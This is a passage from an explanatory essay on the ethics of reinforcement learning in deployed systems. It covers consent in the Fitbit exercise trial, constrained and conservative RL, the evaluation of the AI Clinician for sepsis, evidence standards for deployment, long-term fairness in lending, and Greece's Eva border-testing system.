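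Researchers in both trials asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. This was a humane choice, meant to spare frightened parents from agreeing to an operation that their child might then not receive. It also meant that nobody asked the parents of the baby who died in Michigan. Ware defended the practice, which two ethics boards had approved for his trial, but admitted that withholding information from the other parents raised difficult questions. Most users of a system that learns by exploring are in the position of those other parents, because they receive an option without being told that it was chosen by a random draw.

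### The Fitbit trial

A study of people who use Fitbit, Google's activity tracker, provides evidence that asking for consent is practical in an ordinary app, contrary to a common defence of exploring without it. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, report recruiting users through a card in the app between February and June 2024. An independent ethics board had approved the study, and all 13,463 participants gave informed consent and took part unpaid. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial of RL text messages that also obtained consent and ethics approval, but it had only 195 patients and paid them up to $110 each.

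The participants were adults in the United States who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Lee and colleagues divided them at random into four groups for 60 days:

- a control group of 3,304 people received no extra messages;
- 3,337 received a daily message with its theme and timing chosen at random;
- 3,419 received messages chosen by a fixed rule from a survey they had filled in at the start;
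- 3,403 received messages chosen by an RL algorithm.

The algorithm was a bandit with 12 actions, each pairing one of six themes with one of two delivery times. Its reward was the difference between a person's steps over the next 24 hours and their usual level. It pooled everyone's data and retrained weekly.

In the first month, daily steps rose by 296 more in the RL group than in the control group, 218 more than in the random group, and 238 more than in the fixed-rule group. In the second month, these differences fell to 210, 147 and 135 steps, and the last two were no longer statistically significant. Lee and colleagues had chosen four second-month comparisons in advance as the trial's main test. None of the four was significant, and they did not include the comparison between RL and the control group. The trial is therefore fair evidence that RL beat the other ways of choosing messages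 for a month, but weak evidence that the advantage lasted.

Of the people enrolled, 1,522 (11%) formally withdrew. The rate was highest in the control group, at 13.5%, so most people evidently did not leave because they were being experimented on with messages. Many others wore the device too rarely or turned out to be ineligible. The main analysis covered 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled, and 86% of them were women. Asking for volunteers therefore had a drawback, since an algorithm trained on willing, mostly female Fitbit owners may suit other people less well.

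Everyone in the trial, including the control group, also kept receiving Fitbit's standard reminders to be active. Google needed an ethics board and signed-up volunteers for the study's messages, but it sent the standard reminders to the same people as part of the product. *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* observes that companies typically learn from people without any consent specific to the study.

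### What consent can cover when the policy will change

Informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, but nobody can describe a policy that the system has not learned yet. A person writing a consent form could not have predicted that the Fitbit algorithm would favour messages about planning and the benefits of exercise in its first week, then move towards messages about people's ability to exercise.

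A consent form could still set out the limits. Participants would get one message a day for 60 days, in the morning or the afternoon, from a library of about 155 messages that behavioural scientists had written or checked. They could dismiss any message or turn notifications off. People can agree to a range of actions without knowing which one the system will choose, provided they would accept every action in the range. They also need to know what the system is designed to increase, because friendly messages could be used to raise a company's sales as easily as to improve a user's health.

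The Belmont Report proposes telling people what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, meaning someone who knows that taking part is unnecessary for their own care and wants to decide whether to help. Such a person would want to know that the app sometimes sends a message predicted to work less well, and how often. Even careful researchers can leave this unclear. Lee and colleagues describe their exploration setting inconsistently, so the algorithm may have chosen at random 20–30% of the time or 70–80% of the time. The report allows researchers to withhold some details if disclosure would ruin the study, but not merely because it would inconvenience them. The hidden risks must also be minimal, and there must be a plan to inform people afterwards.

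Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, recommend that studies lasting months ask for consent again at intervals and let people accept some kinds of data collection but not others, which they concede can make predictions less accurate. They also describe a US Food and Drug Administration proposal that makers of adaptive medical software list in advance the changes they expect. A deployer could use such a list to decide when to ask for consent again. Adding a new type of action, changing the reward or exploring more often would require a new request, but weekly retraining within the agreed limits would not.

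A consent form should explain that a person who withdraws will stop receiving messages, but that the shared policy will continue to use what it has already learned from their responses.

Consent also has to be voluntary. A driver who depends on a ride-hailing app for income can hardly refuse to let it explore. Travellers at the Greek border could hardly refuse either, where Eva assigned exploratory tests without asking for individual consent. At a junction with experimental traffic lights, there is no practical moment to ask. In such cases independent review has to protect people in place of consent, so the reviewers should include representatives of drivers, travellers and pedestrians, and should have the power to forbid the system from trying a particular action.

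## Safety and the evidence needed to show it

A reviewer who approves a system's list of actions still has to assess how much harm those actions could do. "Safety" here can mean three duties: the system should do no serious harm while it learns, the learned policy should do no serious harm in use, and the deployer should have adequate evidence on both points before the system affects anyone.

A deployer can meet one of these duties and fail another. A dosing adviser that learns only from past records harms nobody while it learns, but it may recommend dangerous doses afterwards. A hospital that installs an untested adviser fails in its duty to have evidence even if no patient is harmed, because it exposed its patients to a risk without knowing how large it was.

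### Limits on harm

The standard way to build safety into RL is to keep harm out of the reward and give it a budget of its own. The designer defines a cost C for the harm done at each step and looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + \dots\right] \le d$$

The policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping expected harm at or below a limit, d. Researchers call this *constrained RL*. If harm were only a penalty inside the reward, a large enough benefit could offset any amount of it, which the constraint prevents. Many designers discount harm as well as reward, so harm that arrives late counts less toward the limit.

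The constraint limits only average harm, so it can allow serious harm to an individual. Suppose a hospital measures harm in extra days of illness. One policy gives each of 1,000 patients an extra 0.01 days, or about a quarter of an hour. Another gives a single patient ten extra days and the other 999 none. Both average 0.01 days per patient, so a limit of d = 0.01 allows both, although only the second seriously harms anyone.

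Designers can close the gap by limiting either the probability of a serious harm or the average harm among the worst-off patients, called the *conditional value at risk*. With 1,000 patients, the worst-off 1% are ten people. If one of them loses ten days and the other nine lose none, their average loss is one day.

| Rule | 0.01 days to each of 1,000 | 10 days to one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm at most 0.01 days | Allowed | Allowed |
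| Chance of losing over 5 days at most 1 in 2,000 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Average among the worst-off 1% at most 0.5 days | Allowed | Forbidden |

A limit on probability treats every harm past the threshold alike, so losing six days counts the same as dying. The worst-case average takes the size of the harm into account. But both rules assume that the designer knows how often rare harms happen, and finding out takes a lot of data. If n patients in a row come to no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. A hospital would need about 6,000 patients in a row without a serious harm to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. Designers who lack that much data often use a simulator, and the limit is then only as reliable as the simulator.

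All three rules also assume that the cost covers every harm that matters. Any harm the designer left out goes uncounted, as the waiting pedestrians did at the junction.

### Blocking actions and exploring cautiously

A *shield* is software that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that would be unsafe. The emergency brake on the test cars near Nashville worked this way. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) put shields into simulated cars to prevent collisions with other road users. Some were deterministic shields, which rule out danger altogether if their model of the world is right, and others were probabilistic shields, which block actions whose risk is too high. The thesis also deals with delayed observations. A car that sees where a pedestrian was a moment ago has to allow for everywhere the pedestrian could be now.

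A shield depends on someone knowing in advance which actions are dangerous in which situations, and on a safe alternative being available. A car can usually brake, but a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may have no safe option, since too much or too little of a drug can kill. A maximum dose is still worth having, but it only guards against giving too much.

*Conservative exploration* limits how much worse than an existing policy a system may do while it learns. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual version applies to the average over everyone so far. If the permitted shortfall is 0.01 per patient, a system that follows normal practice for 1,000 patients has saved up a shortfall of 10, and it may spend all of it on the next patient. They propose a separate budget η for each patient:

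$$\sum_{t} \max\{V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t),\, 0\} \le \eta$$

V is the value of following the best policy known so far from the patient's current state s, and Q is the value of taking action a first and then returning to that policy. The difference is how much worse the patient is expected to do because of the action. Because of the maximum, a good decision can't offset an earlier bad one. Once half of a patient's budget is used, the algorithm returns to the known policy, and it resumes exploring when a later patient reaches the state where it stopped. In computer tests on treating sepsis and HIV, it learned about as fast as existing methods and broke the per-patient limit much less often.

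The guarantee rests on two strong assumptions: no single action may cause harm greater than η/2, and the system must be able to get from any state to any other reasonably quickly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. But one wrong dose can kill a patient, which violates both assumptions because the harm exceeds the limit and death is irreversible. The method therefore suits settings where harms are small and reversible, and it cannot by itself justify exploration where one mistake could be fatal.

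### Judging a new policy from old decisions

Because of these limits, medical researchers mostly learn policies offline, from past patients' records, and then judge them by off-policy evaluation. The commonest method is *importance weighting*. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

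R_n is the outcome for patient n. The weight w_n is the probability of the patient's treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. If doctors gave a drug to 10% of patients in some condition and the new policy would give it to 90%, each patient who received it gets a weight of 9. For a patient who received several treatments, the weight is the product of the ratios for each decision.

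Suppose a study has four patients, with weights of 9, 1, 1 and 1. The first patient lived and the other three died. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the formula gives 9/4, a survival rate of 225%. Analysts usually avoid rates above 100% by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 9/12, or 75%. This estimate still depends almost entirely on the first patient, and would have been zero if that patient had also died.

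The *effective sample size* measures this dependence. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$\frac{(9+1+1+1)^2}{9^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{144}{84} \approx 1.7$$

These four patients carry the evidence of fewer than two.

Long treatments make this problem much worse. Many learned policies recommend only one action in each state, so any patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once gets a weight of zero. If doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time at each of 13 decisions, only about 1% of patients would match it throughout. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy for sepsis on 3,855 patients and found that on average only 25 had a weight above zero. They called this count the effective sample size, though the formula above would give the same number or a lower one. These patients also had much shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour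 periods, compared with 13 for all patients.

In the same study, a policy of never giving any treatment seemed to do better than the doctors. The only patients who matched it were those who had needed no drugs, and they were healthier to begin with. Another popular check compares death rates with the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the two doses agreed, but a policy that picked doses at random produced much the same curve. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, whatever the policy recommends, so the curve is weak evidence that the policy works.

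Importance weighting is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. No statistical test can confirm this, so clinicians who know what doctors look at have to judge it. Doctors must also have tried each recommended action reasonably often on similar patients, which an analyst can check by looking at the weights.

### The AI Clinician

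The best-known test of these methods concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an RL policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and the policy chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. It received a reward of 100 points if the patient survived and a penalty of 100 if the patient died.

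The researchers built 500 versions of the AI policy and kept the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated value. On 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than the doctors gave, and deaths were lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. The researchers concluded that the value of the AI's choices was on average "reliably higher" than that of the doctors' choices.

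An average of 84.5 on this scale would mean that fewer than 8% of patients died, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the second dataset died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis by adjusting two common treatments would be extraordinary, and later trials make it look less likely. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomised trials in which patients received less fluid, in one case with earlier vasopressors. Mortality was about the same as with more generous fluids. These trials suggest that the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid would not have saved many lives, but they don't refute the system, which was supposed to tailor doses to each patient.

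In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the AI Clinician paper's results. They argued that importance weighting had dropped the hard cases. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but it might not count against the AI if the AI had recommended a different treatment. They also objected to the four-hour periods, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one period, and the record may then show a vasopressor given to someone with normal pressure. In their re-creation, the policy left one patient untreated through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

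The original team (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the re-creation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The objection is fair, and one patient's chart proves little anyway. The team agreed that the no-drug policy scored well only because the method compared it with the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained the AI's score, since the AI recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They had also restricted the AI to fairly common actions, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation.

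The reply shows that the AI had not simply learned to do nothing, but not that the estimated benefit was real. In the other 237 states, at most one decision in 20 matched, and a run of several matches in a row soon becomes very rare. Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said it needed testing on current patients. The deeper problem was already known, as three of the team, including Komorowski, had co-authored the 2018 paper on evaluation, which came out five months before the AI Clinician and used much the same Boston data.

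*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment for assessing the system. A hospital could use such a list even if it doubted the estimate of lives saved.

### Three questions for any study

In January 2019, several of the same researchers published *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues), a two-page guide with three questions for readers of medical RL studies.

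1. **Did the AI have access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions?** Very sick patients may get fluids earlier and still do worse. An analysis that misses how sick they were will blame the fluids.
2. **How big was the data, really?** The number that matters is the effective sample size. It is larger when a policy stays close to what doctors already do, so the method is better at refining existing practice than at discovering new treatments.
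3. **Will the AI behave as intended on future patients?** A policy whose reward is normal blood pressure might cause lasting harm with too much vasopressor. Even a good policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later.

The guide is for readers and places no duty on anyone. A hospital could turn part of it into one:

Before any doctor sees the system's advice, the hospital must obtain the evaluation's effective sample size for patients whose doctors mostly disagreed with the system's policy. It must also obtain the score the evaluation gives to a policy of never treating patients. If the effective sample size is below a minimum the hospital set in advance, or the never-treat policy scores as well as the doctors, the hospital must not count the evaluation as evidence of safety.

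An auditor could check this using two numbers and a dated document. The duty covers disagreements because those are the cases in which the system would change someone's treatment. It would not reveal a factor that nobody recorded.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have followed the guidance. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines when to give drugs that drain excess fluid to hospital patients who are short of breath. The researchers trained a policy on 29,765 stays at a Michigan hospital and tested it on 6,805 later ones. The policy divides patients into 60 states. It leaves the decision to doctors in 36 of them, matches what most doctors chose in 22 and differs from the majority in two.

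Deferring to doctors made the policy easier to evaluate. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the test set. When the researchers removed the rule that defers to doctors, no version of the policy reached 10% of the test set. Estimated mortality fell modestly, from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the margin of error for the reduction just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that involved the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, on an effective sample of 550. The researchers regard such results as only a first step towards testing the policy on current patients.

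A large effective sample does not protect against a flawed reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. Importance weighting was useless because the effective sample was only 0.21%, so Rhee used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a second model to predict results under the new policy. One policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. But disability after three months depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition at admission, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. Rhee estimates that the adjustment might also have removed about a quarter of any real benefit, which is too little to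 explain the drop. Rhee presents one subgroup of patients as "hypothesis-generating", meaning that it might be worth a trial.

Other recent work is less cautious. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that a policy for giving steroids scored 1.94 against 1.84 for doctors, again by fitted Q-evaluation on past records. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the reward described in the paper. Survival adds 1, death subtracts 1, and interim improvements add at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the doctors' average could hardly have exceeded 1.3. Either the evaluation overestimates both policies or the description of the reward is incomplete. The policy also favours using steroids less, although the study excluded patients who never received any.

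According to the review by Nguyen and colleagues, most of the evidence for using RL and similar methods to tailor fluids in sepsis is retrospective and hypothesis-generating. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* presents an RL adviser for stomach infections and says that nobody should yet use it directly for decisions about new patients.

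Researchers have tested RL on current patients where the stakes are lower. The Fitbit and Oralytics trials tested it in people's daily lives, and a proof-of-concept trial of RL for controlling blood sugar in type 2 diabetes appeared in 2023. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* studied how the AI Clinician's advice changes what doctors prescribe, but it used 24 written patient scenarios. Such an experiment can show whether doctors follow the advice, but it can't show whether following it helps patients live longer.

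Sepsis alerts predict the illness without using RL, but they show why testing in real hospitals matters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* compares two of them. In a study of over 590,000 patient encounters with an alert called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors responded within three hours than when they did not, though the patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways. The Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

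### How much evidence is enough

People who agree about all these studies may still disagree about what a deployer has to prove. One possible standard is that the system be as good as current practice. Conservative exploration builds in this standard by treating the existing policy's performance as the minimum. The standard seems reasonable if current practice is acceptable and the system has some other advantage, such as being cheaper. But "as good as" always means "not worse by more than some margin". Suppose 20% of a hospital's sepsis patients die. To show that a system adds no more than two percentage points to this, a trial with the usual error rates would need about 6,000 patients in each group. With a margin of five points it would need only about 1,000, but the hospital would be accepting that the system might cause one extra death for every 20 patients.

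A stricter standard requires the system to be better than current practice. The argument for it is that a new system brings risks that no trial will fully reveal, and patients should get some benefit in return for bearing them. Showing a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18% would also take about 6,000 patients per group, so the stricter standard need not require a larger trial.

The strictest standard requires proof that a system won't cause even rare disasters. Jeter and colleagues appeal to the medical maxim "first, do no harm", and some errors would be bad enough to outweigh years of small gains. Statistics alone can't meet this standard before launch, because a hospital would need about 30,000 patients without a disaster to show that one happens to fewer than one patient in 10,000. Doctors have never had to meet this standard either. The practical answer is to block the actions that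 developers can identify as possible causes of disaster, and to keep monitoring the system after release.

Delay can do harm too. If a system would cut the death rate from sepsis from 20% to 18%, a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year loses 20 lives for each year it waits to use it. Gottesman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that failing to use data that could improve patients' health is unethical, just as sloppy research is. The AI Clinician's designers estimated that even a small percentage fall in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide.

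The same designers noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new sepsis treatments had all failed to reduce mortality. Given that record, a promising idea is more likely to disappoint than to save 20 lives, and it could cause 20 deaths. Nguyen and colleagues recount that strict blood-flow targets strongly influenced early sepsis guidelines until large trials found them no better than ordinary care. In a trial in Africa, patients who received aggressive fluid treatment had worse breathing and more of them died.

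The argument that delaying deployment denies patients a benefit is only as strong as the evidence of that benefit, which is weak for sepsis policies learned from old records. The argument supports running trials sooner more than it supports skipping them. A hospital could first run the system without showing doctors its recommendations, to measure how often it proposes something dangerous. It could then randomise patients between ordinary care and care with the system's advice, with a rule for stopping early if one group clearly does better. A developer that keeps announcing policies that do better on past data but never arranges such a trial is also delaying any benefit to patients.

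The walking app needs far less evidence. A bad message makes someone miss a walk, and the company can withdraw it the next day, so it is enough to show that the app is about as good as before. Deployers should ask for more evidence as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to undo, whether to a patient or an ecosystem.

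## Fairness over a sequence of decisions

A system can be safe on average and still serve one group of people worse than another. Companies usually check for this with measures designed for single predictions. A bank, for example, takes last year's loan applicants, divides them by sex or ethnicity and compares how its model treated each group. This check treats the applicants as a fixed population with known outcomes, but a loan changes how likely the borrower is to repay the next one, and the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that one-off checks are inadequate for unfairness that builds up over time.

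### Three definitions

**Equal treatment at each step** has two common forms. *Demographic parity* means selecting the same share of each group. *Equality of opportunity* means selecting the same share of those in each group who would succeed, such as applicants who would repay a loan. A deployer can test for either after every round of decisions, but a system can pass every test while the differences between the groups grow.

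**Equal long-run outcomes** is a definition of fairness that compares where groups end up. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) measures the gap between groups in how much a policy is expected to improve people's qualifications. Other researchers compare wealth. This definition can conflict with equal treatment along the way. In the lending simulations of *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), policies that eventually brought two groups close together left large gaps between them for the first 20 steps. Applicants refused a loan in those early steps may never benefit from the later equality.

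**The bandit rule** comes from Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*. An algorithm chooses among options j, each of which might be a loan applicant from a different group. With high probability, in every round, the chance π of choosing one option may exceed the chance of choosing another only if its true expected reward f is higher:

$$\pi_j > \pi_{j'} \quad \text{only if} \quad f_j > f_{j'}$$

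Two equally creditworthy applicants must therefore have equal chances of getting a loan, even if one belongs to a group that repays less often on average. The rule also applies while the system is learning, so a bank cannot excuse favouring a weaker applicant by saying it did not yet know which was stronger.

| Definition | What it requires | When to check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment at each step | Equal selection rates, overall or among people who would succeed | After each round | Harm that appears later |
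| Equal long-run outcomes | Similar wealth, qualifications or health in the end | After months or years | Unfairness on the way |
| Bandit rule | Never favouring an option with lower expected reward | Every round | Unequal starting points |

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) lists many other definitions, several of them from economics and network engineering. One of these, named after the philosopher John Rawls, defines fairness as achieving the best possible result for the worst-off group.

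### How an early mistake becomes permanent

Suppose an airport can test 100 travellers a day for an infection. Nobody knows that 2% of travellers from the north and 3% of those from the south are infected. Staff start by testing 100 people from each place and find two infected northerners and one infected southerner. When 3% of people are infected, a sample of 100 contains at most one case about a fifth of the time.

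A system that always tests the riskier-looking group now gives every test to northerners. Their measured rate stays near 2%, while the southerners' measured rate stays at 1% because nobody tests a southerner again. Over the next 30 days, the airport finds about 60 infections when it could have found 90. If it had kept ten tests a day for southerners, their measured rate would on average have reached 2% within ten days, and the system would soon have switched to testing them.

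The airport could not find the mistake in its records, because all the new data are about northerners. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies the same problem in lending and hiring, where a deployer sees results only for the people it accepts. It proves that a gap between groups can exist in the population even when it is zero among accepted people. The extreme case is equality of opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among applicants who would repay. If a bank measures it only on the applicants it accepted, both groups always score 100%.

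A bank can instead use a second model to guess how refused applicants would have done, but the guesses distort the result. For a gap in the share of each group able to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0$$

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and ε is the model's average error on those people. If the bank refuses half of one group and a fifth of the other, and the model overestimates repayment by ten percentage points in both, the measured gap is off by three points. An equal error still produces a bias because the bank refuses the groups at different rates. Their algorithm limits this bias and explores more where the model is unsure. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system that could see every outcome.

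### The price of the bandit rule

The best policy never favours a worse option, so it already satisfies the bandit rule. But Joseph and colleagues found that the rule slows learning, because the algorithm must give two options equal chances until the evidence separates them, however promising one of them looks. With k options, ordinary algorithms start to do reasonably well after a number of rounds proportional to k, whereas any algorithm that obeys the rule may need a number proportional to k³. For ten options, ignoring constants, that means about 1,000 rounds instead of 10.

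*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to systems whose actions affect later situations, by comparing long-term rewards instead of immediate ones. Following the rule can then slow learning much more. In a corridor of 21 rooms, for example, each room has a right-hand door that leads one room further and a left-hand door that leads back to the start. Every room gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which might give 1. If the last room also gives 0.5, the two doors are equally good everywhere, so the algorithm must not favour the right-hand door until it has seen the last room. Until then it has to choose each door with equal probability, and it takes about 2.1 million moves on average to go right 20 times in a row, whereas an algorithm that ignored the rule could reach the last room in 20 moves.

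If the algorithm is allowed to favour an option that is only slightly worse, learning time no longer grows exponentially with the number of situations, but it still grows exponentially with how far ahead the system plans. With two actions, the theoretical minimum is on the order of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, and 2¹⁰⁰ at 0.99. These are worst cases that the researchers constructed, and real problems may be easier. Still, a company that promised strict bandit fairness from a system that plans far ahead probably could not keep its promise.

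The rule also offers only weak protection. Jabbari and colleagues concede that an algorithm could comply even if it favoured group A whenever A was better and chose between them at random whenever B was better.

### How a fair-looking rule can do harm

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to a disadvantaged group after a bank adopts a fairness rule. In its model, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The bank maximises profit within whatever rule applies.

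Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's credit score by 50 points, while a default costs the bank 4 and lowers the score by 100 points. On average, the bank then profits only from people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, but borrowers' scores rise if their chance is above two-thirds. A large group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 have a 90% chance of repaying. A small group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance and 10 have a 75% chance. Everyone else in both groups has a 40% chance.

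| Rule | Loans to large group | Loans to small group | Bank's profit | Average score change in small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 600 | 20 | 310 | +7 |
| Equal lending rates | 600 | 60 | 248 | −4 |
| Equal rates among people who would repay | 600 | 69 | 229 | −8 |
| Best result for the small group | 600 | 30 | 308 | +8 |

Both forms of equal treatment leave the small, disadvantaged group worse off than plain profit-seeking does, because they push the bank to lend to people who will probably default. But if this group also had 1,000 people, in the same proportions, lending to its likely defaulters would cost the bank too much, so the bank would comply with either rule mainly by lending less to the other group. It would then lend to 30% of the disadvantaged group instead of 20%, which is the best result for that group.

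The table shows only one possible outcome. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the groups and on what a default costs. Equality of opportunity can even lead to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than profit-seeking would. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how well the group repays, which is a common reason for wanting such rules. The model covers a single round and assumes that refusing a loan does no harm. Liu and colleagues suggest the alternative in the table's last row, which aims directly at improving the group's later scores while limiting lost profit. Its success depends on how well the bank can predict a loan's effect on the borrower.

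Later work has found cases where fairness benefits the bank. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare policies by the populations they create. Suppose that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve next time than refusing them would. Under the Rawlsian definition, giving fairness too little weight is then worse for the bank and no better for the group. If the rule aims at equal rates instead, the same result also requires the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group to exceed any loss on the other. This is compatible with Liu's result. Both depend on what happens to borrowers the bank would only just accept, which it can find out only by following borrowers after the loan. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that banks that judge themselves by accuracy can see their results improve as applicants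 become less creditworthy, presumably because near-certain defaults are easy to predict.

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which people who keep being refused stop applying. A lender trained for equality of opportunity met the standard early and then went back to maximising profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Penalising the gap in average wealth closed that gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. This result supports outcome-based fairness less than it appears to, because borrowers in the simulator lose no wealth when they default, so a bad loan can hurt only the lender. The simulator therefore excludes the harm that Liu and colleagues identified and inevitably makes generous lending look good.

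A deployer who gets the outcome right must still keep checking. In the model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), groups with equal prospects drift apart by chance and come back together, but a small advantage for one group can make the separation last. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that guarantees fair later outcomes with high confidence, provided that the deployer has data on those outcomes and the world has not changed since the data were collected. These two conditions conflict, because the longer a bank follows its borrowers, the more the economy will have changed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulations of lending, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

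### Eva at the Greek border

Greece's Eva is a useful test because a government used it on the public, across a whole border. From 6 August to 1 November 2020 it chose which travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 entry points. Bastani and colleagues write its objective as

$$\max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,\,e,\,x} T_{x,e}(t)\,R_x(t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x T_{x,e}(t) \le B_e(t), \quad T_{x,e}(t) \le A_{x,e}(t)$$

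T is the number of tests on day t, at entry point e, for travellers with features x, and R is the share of such travellers who are infected. B is the entry point's supply of tests and A is the number of arrivals. Eva's objective was to catch as many infected travellers as possible over the season without running out of tests or testing more people than arrived. The objective has no term for how evenly tests are distributed among different travellers.

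*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, gives the fullest account of Eva. Eva estimated R from about the last two weeks of results. It treated all travellers from a country as one *type*, and checked every week whether any region, age group or gender had notably more infections than the country as a whole. It split off some regions as separate types, but age and gender never proved useful. The designers suspect this was because one person filled in the form for a whole household, so the age and gender on it often belonged to someone else.

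Only one or two in every 1,000 travellers tested positive, which made estimates for small countries unreliable. Eva therefore adjusted those estimates towards the average for countries under the same travel restrictions. This steadied the estimates, but Eva then assessed travellers from small countries partly by infections among people from elsewhere.

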